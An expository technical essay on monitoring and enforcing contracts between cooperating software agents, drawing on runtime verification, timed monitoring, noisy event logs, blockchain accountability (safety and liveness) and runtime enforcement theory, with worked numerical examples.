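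The reason to allow any delay is that B may fail through no fault of its own. Say an honest B tries to answer in every permitted round, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. With *k* = 1, B has two attempts and misses 9% of its deadlines. With *k* = 3, it has four attempts and misses 0.8%. Raising *k* to 4 would cut this to 0.2%, but A would then lose by giving first to a partner that always waits until the last round. So *k* = 3 is about right here if A has to guard against such a partner. Even then, the chance of at least one innocent miss in 100 favours is about 56%, so a contract that ends all dealings at the first miss would probably punish an honest partner sooner or later. (If the message was lost on the way, there is also the question of whether B was at fault at all.)

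A long deadline has the opposite drawback, since the monitor may still report "undecided" after B has decided never to answer. If A keeps giving until the verdict, it loses 2 in each of *k* + 1 rounds, for a total of 8 when *k* = 3 and 22 when *k* = 10. A can limit the loss to 2 by waiting for each answer before giving again, but then the two complete only one exchange every *k* + 1 rounds if B always answers in the last permitted round.

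### When both agents know the last round

When the dealings have a known end, say after round 20, A can check the record after the last round, and any favour still unanswered breaches "answer every favour eventually". *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) calls this offline monitoring, as distinct from online monitoring, where more events will always follow.

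The end of the dealings can serve as a deadline, but it comes too late for early favours. A favour in round 1 leaves B 19 more rounds to answer. If B waits until round 20 and the discount factor is 0.9, A gains from giving only in round 17 or later, so the first 16 rounds are wasted. It is better to keep the deadline of three rounds and add a clause to the contract that every deadline falls in round 20 at the latest. Without that clause, B would have until round 21 to answer a favour from round 18, by which time the dealings would be over.

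A known ending also weakens the most obvious punishment. After round 20, A cannot punish B by refusing further favours, so the penalty for a breach by B in the last round has to be something else, such as forfeiting an asset B has already posted.

### Windows and long-run averages

A contract can tolerate occasional misses if it sets a rate instead of a deadline for each favour. Suppose a favour from B is due in every round, and B promises to give in at least 9 of any 10 consecutive rounds. B breaks this promise exactly when it misses twice within ten consecutive rounds, and the trace up to the second miss is a bad prefix. The monitor is another counter. After a miss it counts down nine rounds, and it reports "broken" if B misses again during those rounds. If B misses rounds 1 and 2, the verdict comes after round 2, without waiting for all ten rounds.

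A monitor can never determine whether B keeps the similar-sounding promise to give 90% of the time in the long run. The long-run average is the value that the running average approaches or, if it keeps swinging, the lowest value it keeps returning to. No finite stretch of moves affects this value, so B can refuse a million times and still reach 100% by always giving afterwards, or give a million times and still end up at 0% by always refusing afterwards.

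Henzinger and colleagues have a theory that covers both cases. They call a quantity safe if a finite trace is enough to refute any wrong claim that its value is at least *v*. They prove that the safe quantities are exactly those computable as the lowest of a series of values, one for each finite part of the trace. The fewest favours in any ten consecutive rounds is such a quantity. However, they show that no finite trace can refute a claim that the average response time is at least *v* or at most *v*, and the same reasoning applies to B's average rate of giving.

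The window promise is the stronger of the two. If B keeps it, B's long-run average is at least 90%, because each block of ten rounds contains at most one miss. But a long-run average of at least 90% does not guarantee that B keeps the window promise, even if B is not cheating. If B misses 5% of rounds at random, its average is 95%, but after any miss there is a 37% chance of another within the next nine rounds, which breaks the promise.

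Such a partner is less likely to break the rule when the window is longer. A given ten-round window contains too many misses 8.6% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a window under "at least 90 of any 100". But the longer window lets B refuse ten times in a row, and A loses 20 if it gives throughout. Choosing the window length therefore risks much the same two errors as choosing *k*.

A monitor can also judge B's record as a whole by its discounted total. *QuAK* (2024), a paper about a software tool for analysing such quantities, reports that automata that compute discounted sums always define safety properties. This is because the remaining rounds can add only a limited amount, which shrinks as time passes.

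Suppose B promises that its favours to A will have a total discounted value of at least 20, counted from round 1 with a discount factor of 0.9. B can provide at most 3 per round before discounting, so the most it could provide in total is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which adds up to 30. If B refuses in the first three rounds, it can still provide 21.87. After a fourth refusal it can provide at most 19.68, so the monitor reports "broken". If B instead provides the full 3 in every round, the total passes 20 in round 11 and the monitor reports "kept".

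From then on, B can refuse indefinitely without breaking its promise. The discounted total is therefore a good measure of what A gained from the whole relationship, but a poor way to secure cooperation in later rounds, whereas the window promise applies equally to every round.

### Deadlines in real time

Software agents often have no natural rounds, so a contract may say "within 30 seconds" instead. Grosen and colleagues work through this kind of promise in their 2022 paper. If A gives at second 20 and B has not given by second 50, the monitor reports "undecided" up to and including second 50 and "broken" after that.

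In the round-based game, the monitor receives an entry for every round, even when both agents are idle, but in real time B produces no entries while it is silent. Bollig points out that a monitor that changes state only when it reads a new event cannot react to silence, so it may need a timeout. With a timeout, the counter becomes a timer that starts when A gives and B owes nothing else, and stops when B gives.

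Time alone can also settle a verdict in B's favour. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is easy to adapt to favours. B promises to give within the first 10 seconds and not to refuse within the first 20. B gives at second 3. At second 7 the verdict is "undecided", because B could still refuse. At second 22 it is "kept", even if B has done nothing since giving.

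They also propose adding to each "undecided" report the shortest time until a final verdict is possible. If A gave at second 20 under the 30-second promise, its monitor has nothing to check until second 50. An agent with thousands of open deals can therefore leave each one alone until a verdict is possible.

These methods depend on an assumption about time. In a mathematical model, infinitely many events can occur before a deadline, for instance at ½, ¾ and ⅞ of a second and so on, so the deadline never arrives. The 2022 paper rules out such runs by requiring that time eventually pass every limit. This assumption can change a monitor's verdict. A system that produces events forever cannot satisfy "Nothing happens after the first hour", so a monitor that makes the assumption reports a breach at once, while one that does not may report "undecided" for the whole hour.

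The wording of a deadline affects how hard it is to monitor. The formula "whenever A gives, B gives within 30 seconds" refers to the future, and such formulas can require a monitor to track several obligations at once. The contract can instead say that at no time has a favour been unanswered for more than 30 seconds, which refers only to the past. Bollig shows that promises of the form "always P", where P is a condition on the past, are monitorable and have deterministic monitors. For timed promises in general, Grosen and colleagues prove that a program can decide whether a promise is monitorable if a deterministic timed automaton describes it, but not if the automaton may be nondeterministic.

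The contract must also specify whose clock counts. If B controls when the next round starts, it can postpone a deadline of three rounds for ever by never starting another. A deadline in seconds prevents this if B does not control the clock. Bollig assumes that the observer sees the same timestamps as the system, which is reasonable if the agents share a clock or if someone stamps every event centrally. Two agents on separate machines may have neither arrangement. Under a 30-second deadline, B may then return A's favour after 29 seconds by its own clock but after 31 seconds by A's. The contract can avoid this dispute by naming one clock and specifying whether B must send the favour or deliver it by the deadline.

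Even an agreed clock has limited precision. Grosen and colleagues adapt their 2022 algorithm to monitors whose timestamps are accurate only to within a given margin. If each timestamp may be up to one second early or late, the measured gap between favour and answer may be off by two seconds. B is then certainly late only if the measured gap exceeds 32 seconds, and certainly on time only if it is at most 28. Between those limits, the monitor cannot determine whether B was late, and waiting longer does not help. A can avoid most such disputes by asking for an answer within 28 seconds and claiming a breach only after 32.

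## What the monitor can see, and whom it can blame

So far we have assumed that the monitor's record is complete and correct. Now suppose that each favour is a backup, in which the giver stores a file for the other agent and sends a receipt. Storing the file costs 2 and sending the receipt costs nothing. If B sends a receipt but stores nothing, B has refused a favour, but A's record shows that B gave one. A's monitor for "never refuse" then reports "undecided" for ever, even though it works as designed.

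### Breaches that leave no mark

A monitor can detect a breach only if the breach makes a difference to the record, either at once or later. Engineers who look for hidden faults in machines study this under the name of diagnosability. Bollig calls a system diagnosable with delay *D* if, *D* steps after any hidden fault, the observer can be certain that a fault has occurred. The observer is certain when every run that fits its observations contains a fault. Three of the small systems in his notes carry over to backups:

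- A tries to restore every file two rounds after the receipt. A false receipt then always comes to light two rounds later.
- A never tries to restore anything. Runs with and without false receipts look the same for ever, so no monitor can tell them apart.
- A tries to restore every file at some point, but nothing limits how long it waits. Every false receipt comes to light eventually, but for any number *D* there is a run in which A still has not noticed after *D* rounds.

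The third case has the same weakness as a promise to answer "eventually", and A can fix it the same way, by setting a deadline for its own tests.

To check whether a system is diagnosable with delay *D*, we look for two runs that produce the same observations up to some round *k* + *D*, where one run has a fault in round *k* and the other has no fault up to round *k* + *D*. If such a pair exists, no monitor can always tell by round *k* + *D* whether a fault has occurred. Otherwise, some monitor catches every fault within *D* rounds and never raises a false alarm. For a finite-state model, a program can search for such a pair in polynomial time, so A can find out before the deal whether its planned tests are good enough.

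Bollig also proves that a single observer can confirm innocence as quickly as guilt. If every false receipt is detected within two rounds, and none has been detected by round 10, B was honest up to round 8. A can never confirm the whole promise "never refuse", but it can clear B's conduct up to two rounds ago and release the part of the deposit that covers those rounds.

When several observers do not share their records, they may be able to detect every breach but not confirm compliance, or the reverse. Suppose either A or another agent, C, notices each false receipt, but they never both notice the same one. Neither can then clear B, because the other may have noticed a breach. Bollig also gives a system with the opposite problem, in which some observer can always confirm an honest run but nobody can be certain of a fault. A and C can solve both problems by pooling their records.

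All these results depend on the model of what can happen. If disks sometimes fail, a failed restore no longer proves that B cheated, because an honest run can look exactly the same.

### Missing, swapped and altered records

Errors can also arise between the event and the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, distinguish four kinds: missing entries, neighbouring entries in swapped order, entries with altered content, and duplicate entries. They note that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that gaps in drone data can cause spurious readings, so engineers have to tune the monitors by hand.

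The harm an error does depends on the promise. The table shows how one bad entry can affect the verdict on two of B's promises, if each entry records one round.

| Error in one entry | "Never refuse" | "Answer within three rounds" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Can hide a breach | Can hide a breach or invent one |
| Swapped with the next | No effect | Can hide a breach or invent one |
| Repeated | No effect | Can invent a breach |
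| Altered | Can hide a breach or invent one | Can hide a breach or invent one |

A promise is immune to a kind of error if that error can never change the verdict. "Never refuse" is immune to swaps and repetitions, because they can't add a refusal to a record that has none or remove every refusal from a record that has some. The deadline promise isn't immune to any of the four kinds of error, since it depends on counting rounds. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) makes the same point about distributed systems, where a network that only reorders the evidence changes verdicts even when nothing fails.

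*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that a monitor that treats an incomplete record as complete may miss a breach or accuse an honest agent. The paper proposes describing how events get lost and building the monitor around that description. For the three-round deadline, A's monitor can handle a gap by tracking every state it might be in. Suppose B has one round left to answer, and the entry for that round is missing. B has either answered, which puts the monitor in "clear", or missed the deadline, which puts it in "broken". The monitor tracks both states and reports "undecided". If B later misses another deadline, both possibilities lead to "broken", and the monitor can report a breach without the missing entry.

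Late entries need similar care. The simplest method is to hold back all entries until the record is in order again, but *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) argues that this can delay a verdict the monitor could already give. If the entry for round 5 is late and the entry for round 6 shows a refusal, B has broken "never refuse" whatever happened in round 5. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, built a monitor that works directly on a record with late entries. Their prototype handled hundreds of events per second with messages arriving out of order.

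Altered entries are harder to handle because nothing marks them as wrong. Ferguson and colleagues show what a monitor can still conclude if at most *l* entries are wrong. To be sure that something happened at least *k* times, the monitor must see it at least *k* + *l* times, and no weaker test is safe. Suppose the contract penalises B for three or more refusals in 100 rounds, and up to two entries may be wrong. A can be sure of a breach only if the record shows at least five refusals. A can be sure that B kept the promise only if the record shows none, since two real refusals may have been changed to favours. If the record shows one to four refusals, A can't be sure either way.

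A second channel can recover some of the lost certainty, even if it is also unreliable. Suppose B numbers its receipts, the first channel may swap one pair of neighbouring receipts, and the second may alter one entry. If both channels deliver 1, 2, 3, 4, the first three receipts are certainly right. If the first channel had swapped two of the four, the second would have needed to alter two entries to deliver the same sequence, and it can alter only one. The fourth remains doubtful because the first channel may have swapped it with an entry that A has not seen yet.

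### Accusing the innocent

These guarantees need a limit on the number of errors, and often nobody can give one. A may have only an error rate. If the monitor wrongly reports a refusal in 1% of rounds, the chance that an honest B is falsely accused at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Over 500 rounds, it is above 99%.

An accusation may also be weak evidence, and it becomes weaker as refusals become rarer. Suppose agents refuse in one round in a thousand, and the monitor catches every refusal but also reports a refusal in about 1% of the rounds where the agent gave. In 100,000 rounds it reports 100 real refusals and about 1,000 false ones, so about ten in eleven accusations are against an agent that gave.

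A can wait for several accusations before it acts. An honest B receives at least two in 100 rounds with probability 26%, at least three with probability 8%, and at least four with probability 2%. But if A acts only on the fourth, B can refuse about three times without consequences, which leaves B better off by 6 and A worse off by 9.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model parties who must act on such evidence. The members of a cartel see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold too much, or only that demand was weak. In the model's equilibrium, a price below a trigger level starts a price war of fixed length, after which the members restrict output again.

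No member cheats in this equilibrium, and every member can work that out, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They still have to fight the price war, because if they excused the low price for that reason, cheating would become profitable and some member would cheat.

We can calculate the resulting loss in the favour game. Suppose A and B see only a shared alarm, which sometimes goes off when both give, and more often when one refuses. After an alarm, both refuse for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to giving. The discount factor is again 0.9. The punishment must last long enough that the extra 2 from refusing is not worth the higher risk of an alarm.

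| Alarm when both give | Alarm when one refuses | Shortest punishment that works | Gains lost, though nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 3 rounds | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 5 rounds | 33% |
| 10% | 50% | None | All |

In the second row, the pair cooperates for ten rounds on average and then spends five rounds punishing a breach that never happened. In the last row, even the threat of refusing forever is too weak to deter a refusal, because a refusal doesn't raise the chance of an alarm enough.

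Research on norms in multi-agent systems has mostly looked for rules that avoid false accusations altogether. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) study which norms a monitor can check when it cannot tell certain runs apart. If an obedient run and a disobedient one look the same, the monitor must flag both or neither. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) propose keeping the monitor and replacing a norm it cannot check with the checkable one that misses the fewest violations of the original.

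In the backup example, ignoring disk failures, A might replace "B stores every file" with "B produces a file whenever A asks for it". An honest B can always comply, so a failure proves that B broke the original promise. A therefore never punishes an honest B, but it misses any unstored file that it doesn't ask for. Green and Porter's firms instead accept punishing the innocent to deter cheating. The better approach for A depends on how much it loses from wrongful punishment and from undetected cheating, and A can detect more cheating by asking for more files.

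### Contradictions and silence

Some breaches leave a certificate of guilt, meaning evidence that could not exist if the accused had been honest, whatever the error rate. Suppose B can do one favour per round and signs its messages with a key that nobody else has. B sends A a signed message that its favour in round 7 goes to A, and sends C a signed message that the same favour goes to C. An honest B would never sign both. Once A and C compare messages, they can prove the breach by showing both to anyone, even someone who knows nothing about the network or about how honest A and C are.

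A failure to send a message leaves no evidence. If A complains to C that B's favour never arrived, B may have sent nothing, the network may have lost the message, or A may have received it and be lying. In all three cases, C sees only A's complaint. If C punishes B on A's word, A can frame B whenever it likes, but if C ignores the complaint, B can cheat.

Blockchain designers have worked out this difference in the most detail. A group of computers, called nodes, keeps a shared ledger by voting on which transactions to add next. The protocol is safe if no two honest nodes ever hold conflicting ledgers, and live if every transaction is eventually added. In many such protocols, a decision needs votes from more than two thirds of the nodes. If 100 nodes confirm two conflicting decisions in the same round of voting, each with 67 votes, then at least 34 nodes have signed both. The protocol thus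 has accountable safety, meaning that whenever safety fails, the honest nodes hold proof against a large group of culprits and never against an honest node.

Accountable safety makes it possible to fine the culprits. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, the nodes that vote lock up coins as collateral, and the protocol destroys the coins of those that provably cheat. Tas, Tse and colleagues (2022), in *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security*, show that the proof may come too late. An attacker can buy the old keys of nodes that have already withdrawn their coins and use the keys to sign a false history. When the contradiction is discovered, there is no collateral left to destroy. Tas and colleagues prove that no proof-of-stake protocol can guarantee the fine without an outside source of trust to establish which history came first. Many blockchains rely on informal agreement among their users for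 this. Because that agreement is slow, nodes must wait to withdraw their coins, for 21 days in the Cosmos network. Babylon, the protocol Tas and colleagues propose, instead records checkpoints on Bitcoin, which cut the wait to under five hours in their tests.

### Proving that someone stayed silent

In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues (2025) ask when a group of nodes can prove that some of its members halted the ledger by withholding votes. They first require the ledger to make progress by a deadline, rather than "eventually". It is still hard to distinguish a node that sent nothing from one whose messages the network delayed.

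The answer depends on how often the network delivers messages on time. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time limit. In a partially synchronous one, messages may take arbitrarily long until some unknown moment, after which the limit always holds. Lewis-Pye and colleagues introduce *x*-partially-synchronous networks to cover the range in between. In these networks, the limit may fail in at most a fraction *x* of the periods in any sufficiently long stretch of time. The network is synchronous when *x* = 0 and partially synchronous when *x* = 1. They consider it plausible to assume that the internet has a message limit of seconds, periods of tens of seconds and stretches of tens of hours, with *x* in the tens of percent.

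Their protocol is a variant of Tendermint, an existing voting protocol, and assigns blame as follows:

1. Voting proceeds in views. In each view, a randomly chosen leader proposes new transactions and the nodes vote on them twice. In an additional third vote, each node states whether all the transactions it was waiting for have gone through.
2. Each node passes on everything it receives. So if node P has the leader's proposal and the network is working, node Q must have the proposal shortly afterwards. If Q had no valid reason to withhold its vote, and P still receives none, P blames Q. The protocol leaves longer pauses between its steps than the original Tendermint, so that P can safely draw this conclusion.
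3. The nodes continually exchange signed copies of what they have received. If transactions get stuck, every honest node uses these copies to work out who blamed whom, and applies a rule that picks out the culprits.
4. Each node signs accusations against the culprits it has found. Accusations from a majority of nodes form a certificate of guilt.

The rule in step 3 has to allow for views in which the network failed and honest nodes were blamed. While the network works, honest nodes never blame each other, so if more than half of the nodes are honest, no honest node is blamed by a majority. If the leader is also honest but the ledger makes no progress, every honest node blames the same group, which makes up at least a third of all nodes. A dishonest leader can waste a view without exposing this group, so the protocol combines views into periods long enough that nearly every period includes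 an honest leader.

Suppose a system has 60 nodes, at most 29 of them dishonest, and makes no progress for ten periods. Every period has an honest leader, and the network worked in at least six of the periods, but nobody knows which ones.

- In each working period, a majority blames at least 20 nodes, all of them dishonest. Any two of these groups share at least 11 members, because only 29 nodes are dishonest.
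- The rule keeps only those periods in which a majority blames at least 20 nodes, and whose blamed group shares at least 10 members with the groups of at least half of the periods. All the working periods pass this test. If a period in which the network failed also passes, its group shares at least 10 members with the group of some working period, so it contains at least 10 dishonest nodes.
- Say all ten periods pass. Dishonest nodes then appear in the blamed groups at least 6 × 20 + 4 × 10 = 160 times. Spread over at most 29 nodes, that is more than five times each on average, so at least one node appears six times or more.
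- An honest node can appear only in the periods when the network failed, so at most four times. Any node that appears six times is therefore guilty.

The method works whenever *x* is below 1/2 and fewer than half of the nodes are dishonest. It usually identifies many culprits. For example, with 300 nodes, up to 120 of them dishonest, and a network that fails 20% of the time, it identifies about 90. No method could guarantee more than about 100, because about 100 silent nodes are enough to stop the ledger, and the other dishonest nodes can behave correctly.

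Lewis-Pye and colleagues also prove that both limits are necessary for protocols that meet the usual standards of safety and liveness. Suppose half of the nodes fall silent and the other half produce a certificate against one of the silent nodes. Now suppose instead that the second half are dishonest, cut themselves off from the first half, and otherwise behave exactly as before. They produce the same certificate, but this time the accused is honest. This argument holds even on a perfect network. A and B can't settle the matter between themselves for the same reason, since one dishonest agent out of two is already half. They need witnesses, and most of the participants must be honest.

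The limit on *x* follows from a similar swap. Suppose one group of nodes is cut off during the first half of an interval, and another group during the second half. The first group may have staged its outage and the network caused the second group's, or the reverse. The same messages arrive at the same times in both cases. If the network may fail half of the time, both cases are possible, so any certificate of the guilty group's fault in one case would also be valid in the other, where that group is innocent.

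| | Accountable safety | Accountable liveness |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Two honest nodes hold conflicting ledgers | A transaction misses its deadline |
| Evidence | Contradictory signed messages | Many nodes' testimony that messages were missing |
| Network | No additional assumptions | Must work more than half of the time |
| Dishonest nodes | All but two | Fewer than half |

A certificate for silence is therefore weaker than one for contradiction. It proves guilt only if the network was as reliable as the protocol assumes, and the certificate cannot show that it was. It is also slow, because a transaction has to be stuck for a whole period and the certificate may follow two periods later. If a period lasts tens of hours, that adds up to days.

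Ethereum, a large proof-of-stake blockchain, takes a rougher approach. If the ledger stalls, its "inactivity leak" gradually reduces the stake of every inactive node until the active nodes hold a large enough share to continue. Lewis-Pye and colleagues call this a heuristic whose guarantees remain unclear. The leak resembles Green and Porter's price wars, since an honest node that has been disconnected loses stake along with the saboteurs, and the ledger resumes without anyone establishing who was to blame.

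### Facts outside the record

Signatures and ledgers show who sent which message, but not whether B's backup can be restored or whether a parcel arrived. For such facts, a smart contract depends on a data feed, called an oracle in the blockchain literature. The feed's signature proves who made the report, but the report may still be false.

The reporter's incentives then matter as much as its accuracy. If B would lose a deposit of 30, B gains by paying the reporter anything less than 30 for a favourable report, so a reporter with less than 30 to lose is a poor choice. Using several reporters helps against honest mistakes. If three reporters each err independently 5% of the time, the majority errs 0.7% of the time, but the benefit is much smaller if all three read the same website. A contract can also pay only the reporters who agree with the majority, but then each earns most by predicting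 what the others will say, which is usually, but not necessarily, the truth.

A's reports of B's conduct are unreliable for similar reasons. If A receives B's deposit after a breach, A profits from a false complaint. The agents can rely less on such reports if the receiver of each favour signs a receipt confirming that the file restores correctly. A may still take a favour and refuse to sign, but B then stops giving and has lost only 2, the same as from an open refusal.

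Some promises would require judgement even if the monitor recorded every action. Suppose B promises to make a good-faith effort to restore A's files after a crash. A record of every command B ran may not settle whether B tried hard enough, because that also depends on what B knew and what else it could have done. A may be sure that B did not try but be unable to prove it to anyone else.

A and B can replace the phrase with something countable, such as three attempts within an hour. The monitor can check that, but B could comply by making three attempts it knows will fail. Or they can name a judge, either a person or a language model, and promise to abide by the ruling. The monitor then only has to read the ruling, as it would any other event.

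That moves the difficulty from the monitor to the judge, whose rulings will also sometimes be wrong. A judge that relies on B's account of its efforts is especially easy to mislead, since a language model can quickly write a plausible account whatever B actually did. A judge does better with evidence that B could not easily have produced without making the effort, such as the files themselves.

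## From detecting a breach to preventing it

The monitor for "never refuse" reports B's first refusal only after A has done a favour and lost 2. If the two deal with each other for many rounds, A can stop doing favours and accept the loss of 2 in exchange for learning that B refuses. If they meet only once, or if one favour is much larger than the others, the report comes too late to help.

To prevent the loss, a monitor has to control events before they take effect. A monitor with that control is called an enforcer, and it can block, delay, replace or add events. Suppose A and B send their moves to an enforcer, which then carries them out. If B refuses, the enforcer can drop A's favour, and A ends the round with 0 instead of −2. But B has still broken its promise, and A still hasn't received a favour. To keep the promise on B's behalf, the enforcer would need more power and control over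 different events.

### Stopping the run

Schneider's monitors have the least power, since they can only let each step through or end the run. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms are monitors of this kind.

These monitors can enforce only safety properties because they have to decide from the run so far. Suppose B has promised to return every favour eventually, and A has just done B a favour. The run could end at any moment, before B returns it. If the enforcer halts B, it may stop an honest agent that was about to return the favour. If it lets B carry on, B may never return it, and since B breaks this promise by doing nothing, the enforcer has no later step to stop.

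It is easy to prevent breaches by blocking too much. Schneider points out that an enforcer for a strict rule also enforces every looser one, and the strictest rule forbids everything. An enforcer that blocks all of B's moves prevents every refusal, but nobody gains from it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, therefore judge enforcers by two requirements:

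- *Soundness*: whatever B tries to do, the events that take effect keep the promise.
- *Transparency*: if the run B intends already keeps the promise, the events that take effect are equivalent to that run.

A monitor was sound if it never gave a wrong verdict, but an enforcer's soundness concerns what actually happens. An enforcer that blocks everything is sound for "never refuse" but not transparent, while one that lets everything through is only transparent.

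Ligatti and colleagues prove that, if "equivalent" means "identical", halting enforcers can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties that a program can check, except the rule that every run breaks, including the run in which nothing happens. An enforcer cannot meet both requirements for that rule because no outcome is permitted.

Enforcers that work by halting are easy to combine. Schneider notes that running several in a row enforces all their rules at once, so a contract can have one for each safety clause. But halting also ends everything else B was doing. If the enforcer shuts B down to prevent a single refusal in round 5, the trace contains no refusal, but A and B also lose the joint gain of 2 from every later round in which they would both have given.

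### Holding events back

Ligatti and colleagues also study a stronger enforcer, which they call an edit automaton. It can suppress an event that B attempts, and it can insert an event that B did not attempt. With both powers it can also hold an event back, by suppressing it now and inserting it later. This gives a general method:

1. Suppress each event as it arrives and keep a copy.
2. After each event, check whether the whole run so far keeps the promise.
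3. If it does, insert all the held events in their original order. If not, keep holding them.

Databases treat transactions in much the same way, collecting changes and making them visible only when the transaction is complete.

Suppose both agents' favours pass through such an enforcer, and B has promised to answer every favour eventually. When A gives, the enforcer holds the favour, because B owes an answer. When B gives, B no longer owes an answer, and both favours take effect. If B never gives, A's favour never takes effect, and A loses nothing. B's reward for refusing falls from 3 to 0, which is less than the 1 it gets from an exchange.

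A monitor can never reach a verdict on this promise, but an enforcer can secure it by keeping A's favour from taking effect until B has answered. The enforcer can do this without knowing whether B will answer.

The method works for promises that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run keeps such a promise if and only if there are infinitely many points at which the run so far keeps it. When the run keeps the promise, the enforcer repeatedly reaches points where it can release the events it is holding, so every event eventually takes effect. When the run breaks the promise, the enforcer releases nothing after the last such point. The promise has to specify which unfinished runs count as keeping it. For "answer every favour eventually", they are the runs in which B owes nothing.

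Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The table is for an enforcer that can suppress and insert every event. It leaves out time, so a trace contains only favours and refusals.

| B's promise | Halting enforcer | Enforcer that can hold events |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the partner's last move | Yes | Yes |
| Give at least once | No | Only if a run with no events counts as keeping it |
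| Answer every favour eventually | No | Yes |
| Answer each favour separately, eventually | No | No |
| Refuse only finitely often | No | No |

An enforcer that releases events whenever the run so far satisfies the commitment cannot enforce "refuse only finitely often". Every finite run satisfies that commitment, so the enforcer would release every event, even if B refused forever.

The difference between the two promises to answer favours comes from overlapping debts. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If it always opens a new resource before closing the previous one, it closes every resource, but they are never all closed at once. Likewise, suppose B has to answer each favour separately. A does favours 1 and 2, B answers 1, A does favour 3, B answers 2, and so on. B answers every favour but always owes at least one, so the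 enforcer holds everything for ever and neither party receives anything, even though both are honest.

A and B can avoid this problem by agreeing to have only one favour open at a time or by agreeing that the order of unrelated favours does not matter. In the second case, the enforcer can release favour 1 with its answer while it still holds favour 2. The definition of transparency allows this because the parties may choose what counts as an equivalent run.

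If every run ends, all promises are renewal properties, and an enforcer of this kind can secure any promise that a program can check and that the empty run satisfies. But the enforcer can delay favours so long that they lose most of their value. In a deal of 20 rounds, it may have to hold A's first favour until the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, a favour worth 3 in round 1 is worth about 0.4 in round 20. Ligatti and colleagues' definition of transparency ignores such delays, since it compares only which events take effect and in what order.

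### What the enforcer controls

An enforcer can hold a favour only if nobody needs it in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example of an event that no enforcer can hold. The enforcer cannot wait to see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send the message, because the reply comes only if the message was sent. The same problem arises if B wants its own file safely stored before it stores A's, because the enforcer is then waiting for B's favour while B waits for A's. Ligatti and colleagues add that an enforcer may be unable to insert an event, for instance because it lacks a secret key.

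Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, build these limits into the theory. They start from a distinction that Basin and several co-authors drew in 2013, between events that a monitor can prevent and events that it can only observe, and extend it to four kinds:

| Kind of event | Can the enforcer block it? | Can the enforcer add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
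| Suppressible | Yes | No | A receipt that only B can sign |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request is handled |
| Observable | No | No | The end of a round |

In Schneider's model every event is suppressible, and in Ligatti and colleagues' model every event is controllable. Khoury and Hallé consider their own model, which mixes types of event, more realistic. In their model, an enforcer can hold back part of a run only if every event in that part is controllable, because it must first suppress each event and then insert it.

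These distinctions matter most for deadlines. If B promises to return A's favour within three rounds, a monitor detects every breach. But the breach is complete only when the third round ends, and no enforcer can block the end of a round. If only B can store the file, the enforcer also cannot add the missing favour. The last event it could have blocked was A's favour. Blocking that would prevent every breach but also every exchange with an honest B, so the enforcer would not be transparent.

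Being able to judge a promise therefore does not imply being able to enforce it, or vice versa. A monitor can judge the deadline promise, but an enforcer without power over B's disk cannot secure it. An enforcer that can hold A's favour can secure "answer every favour eventually", even though a monitor cannot judge it.

For each clause, A should identify the event that would complete a breach. If it is a payment, message or deletion that passes through the enforcer, the enforcer can block it. If it is a deadline passing, the enforcer must be able to do what B has failed to do, which it can if B has handed over the necessary resources in advance. This is easy with a deposit, because the enforcer can pay A from it without B's help, but the enforcer can't restore a file that B never stored.

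### When actions cannot be undone

Many actions that agents take can be neither held nor reversed. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what an enforcer can still do in that case. Ray's enforcer is a gate that receives each proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. It bases this decision on the proposed action, the actions that have already taken effect and certain facts it can look up, which the main theorem assumes are correct.

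Ray's version of transparency is stricter than the one above. If the agent proposes a run that keeps the promise, each action must take effect unchanged at the same step the agent proposes it. Delaying an action counts as changing it.

Theorem 1 states that a gate can then enforce a promise, provided at least one run keeps it, if and only if the promise is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise which finite runs have not yet broken it. In Ray's model, that memory consists of a fixed set of states, counters (possibly including one for each partner) and a limited number of stored values. For example, a limit on what B may pay each partner needs one counter per partner.

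One direction is simple. For a safety property, the gate blocks an action exactly when it would turn the run into a bad prefix. A compliant agent never proposes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it. For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces a promise that is not a safety property:

1. Some infinite run then breaks the promise even though every finite part of it could still continue into a run that keeps it.
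2. Let an agent propose the actions of that run one by one.
3. At each step, the gate has seen nothing that rules out a compliant agent. Transparency requires it to leave compliant agents alone, so it must allow the action.
4. The gate therefore allows the whole run, and the promise is broken.

(This argument needs soundness in the ordinary sense, where an infinite run has to keep the promise. Ray's formal definition only requires that the run contain no bad prefix. A promise with no bad prefixes would then be trivially enforceable by a gate that allows everything, which is clearly not what the theorem means.)

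Ray's Proposition 1 shows what the gate loses compared with an edit automaton. The table shows which actions take effect when the promise is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation.

| Proposed run | Gate that allows the payment | Gate that blocks the payment | Edit automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then confirm | Pay, confirm | Confirm only | Pay, confirm |
| Pay, and never confirm | Pay only | Nothing | Nothing |

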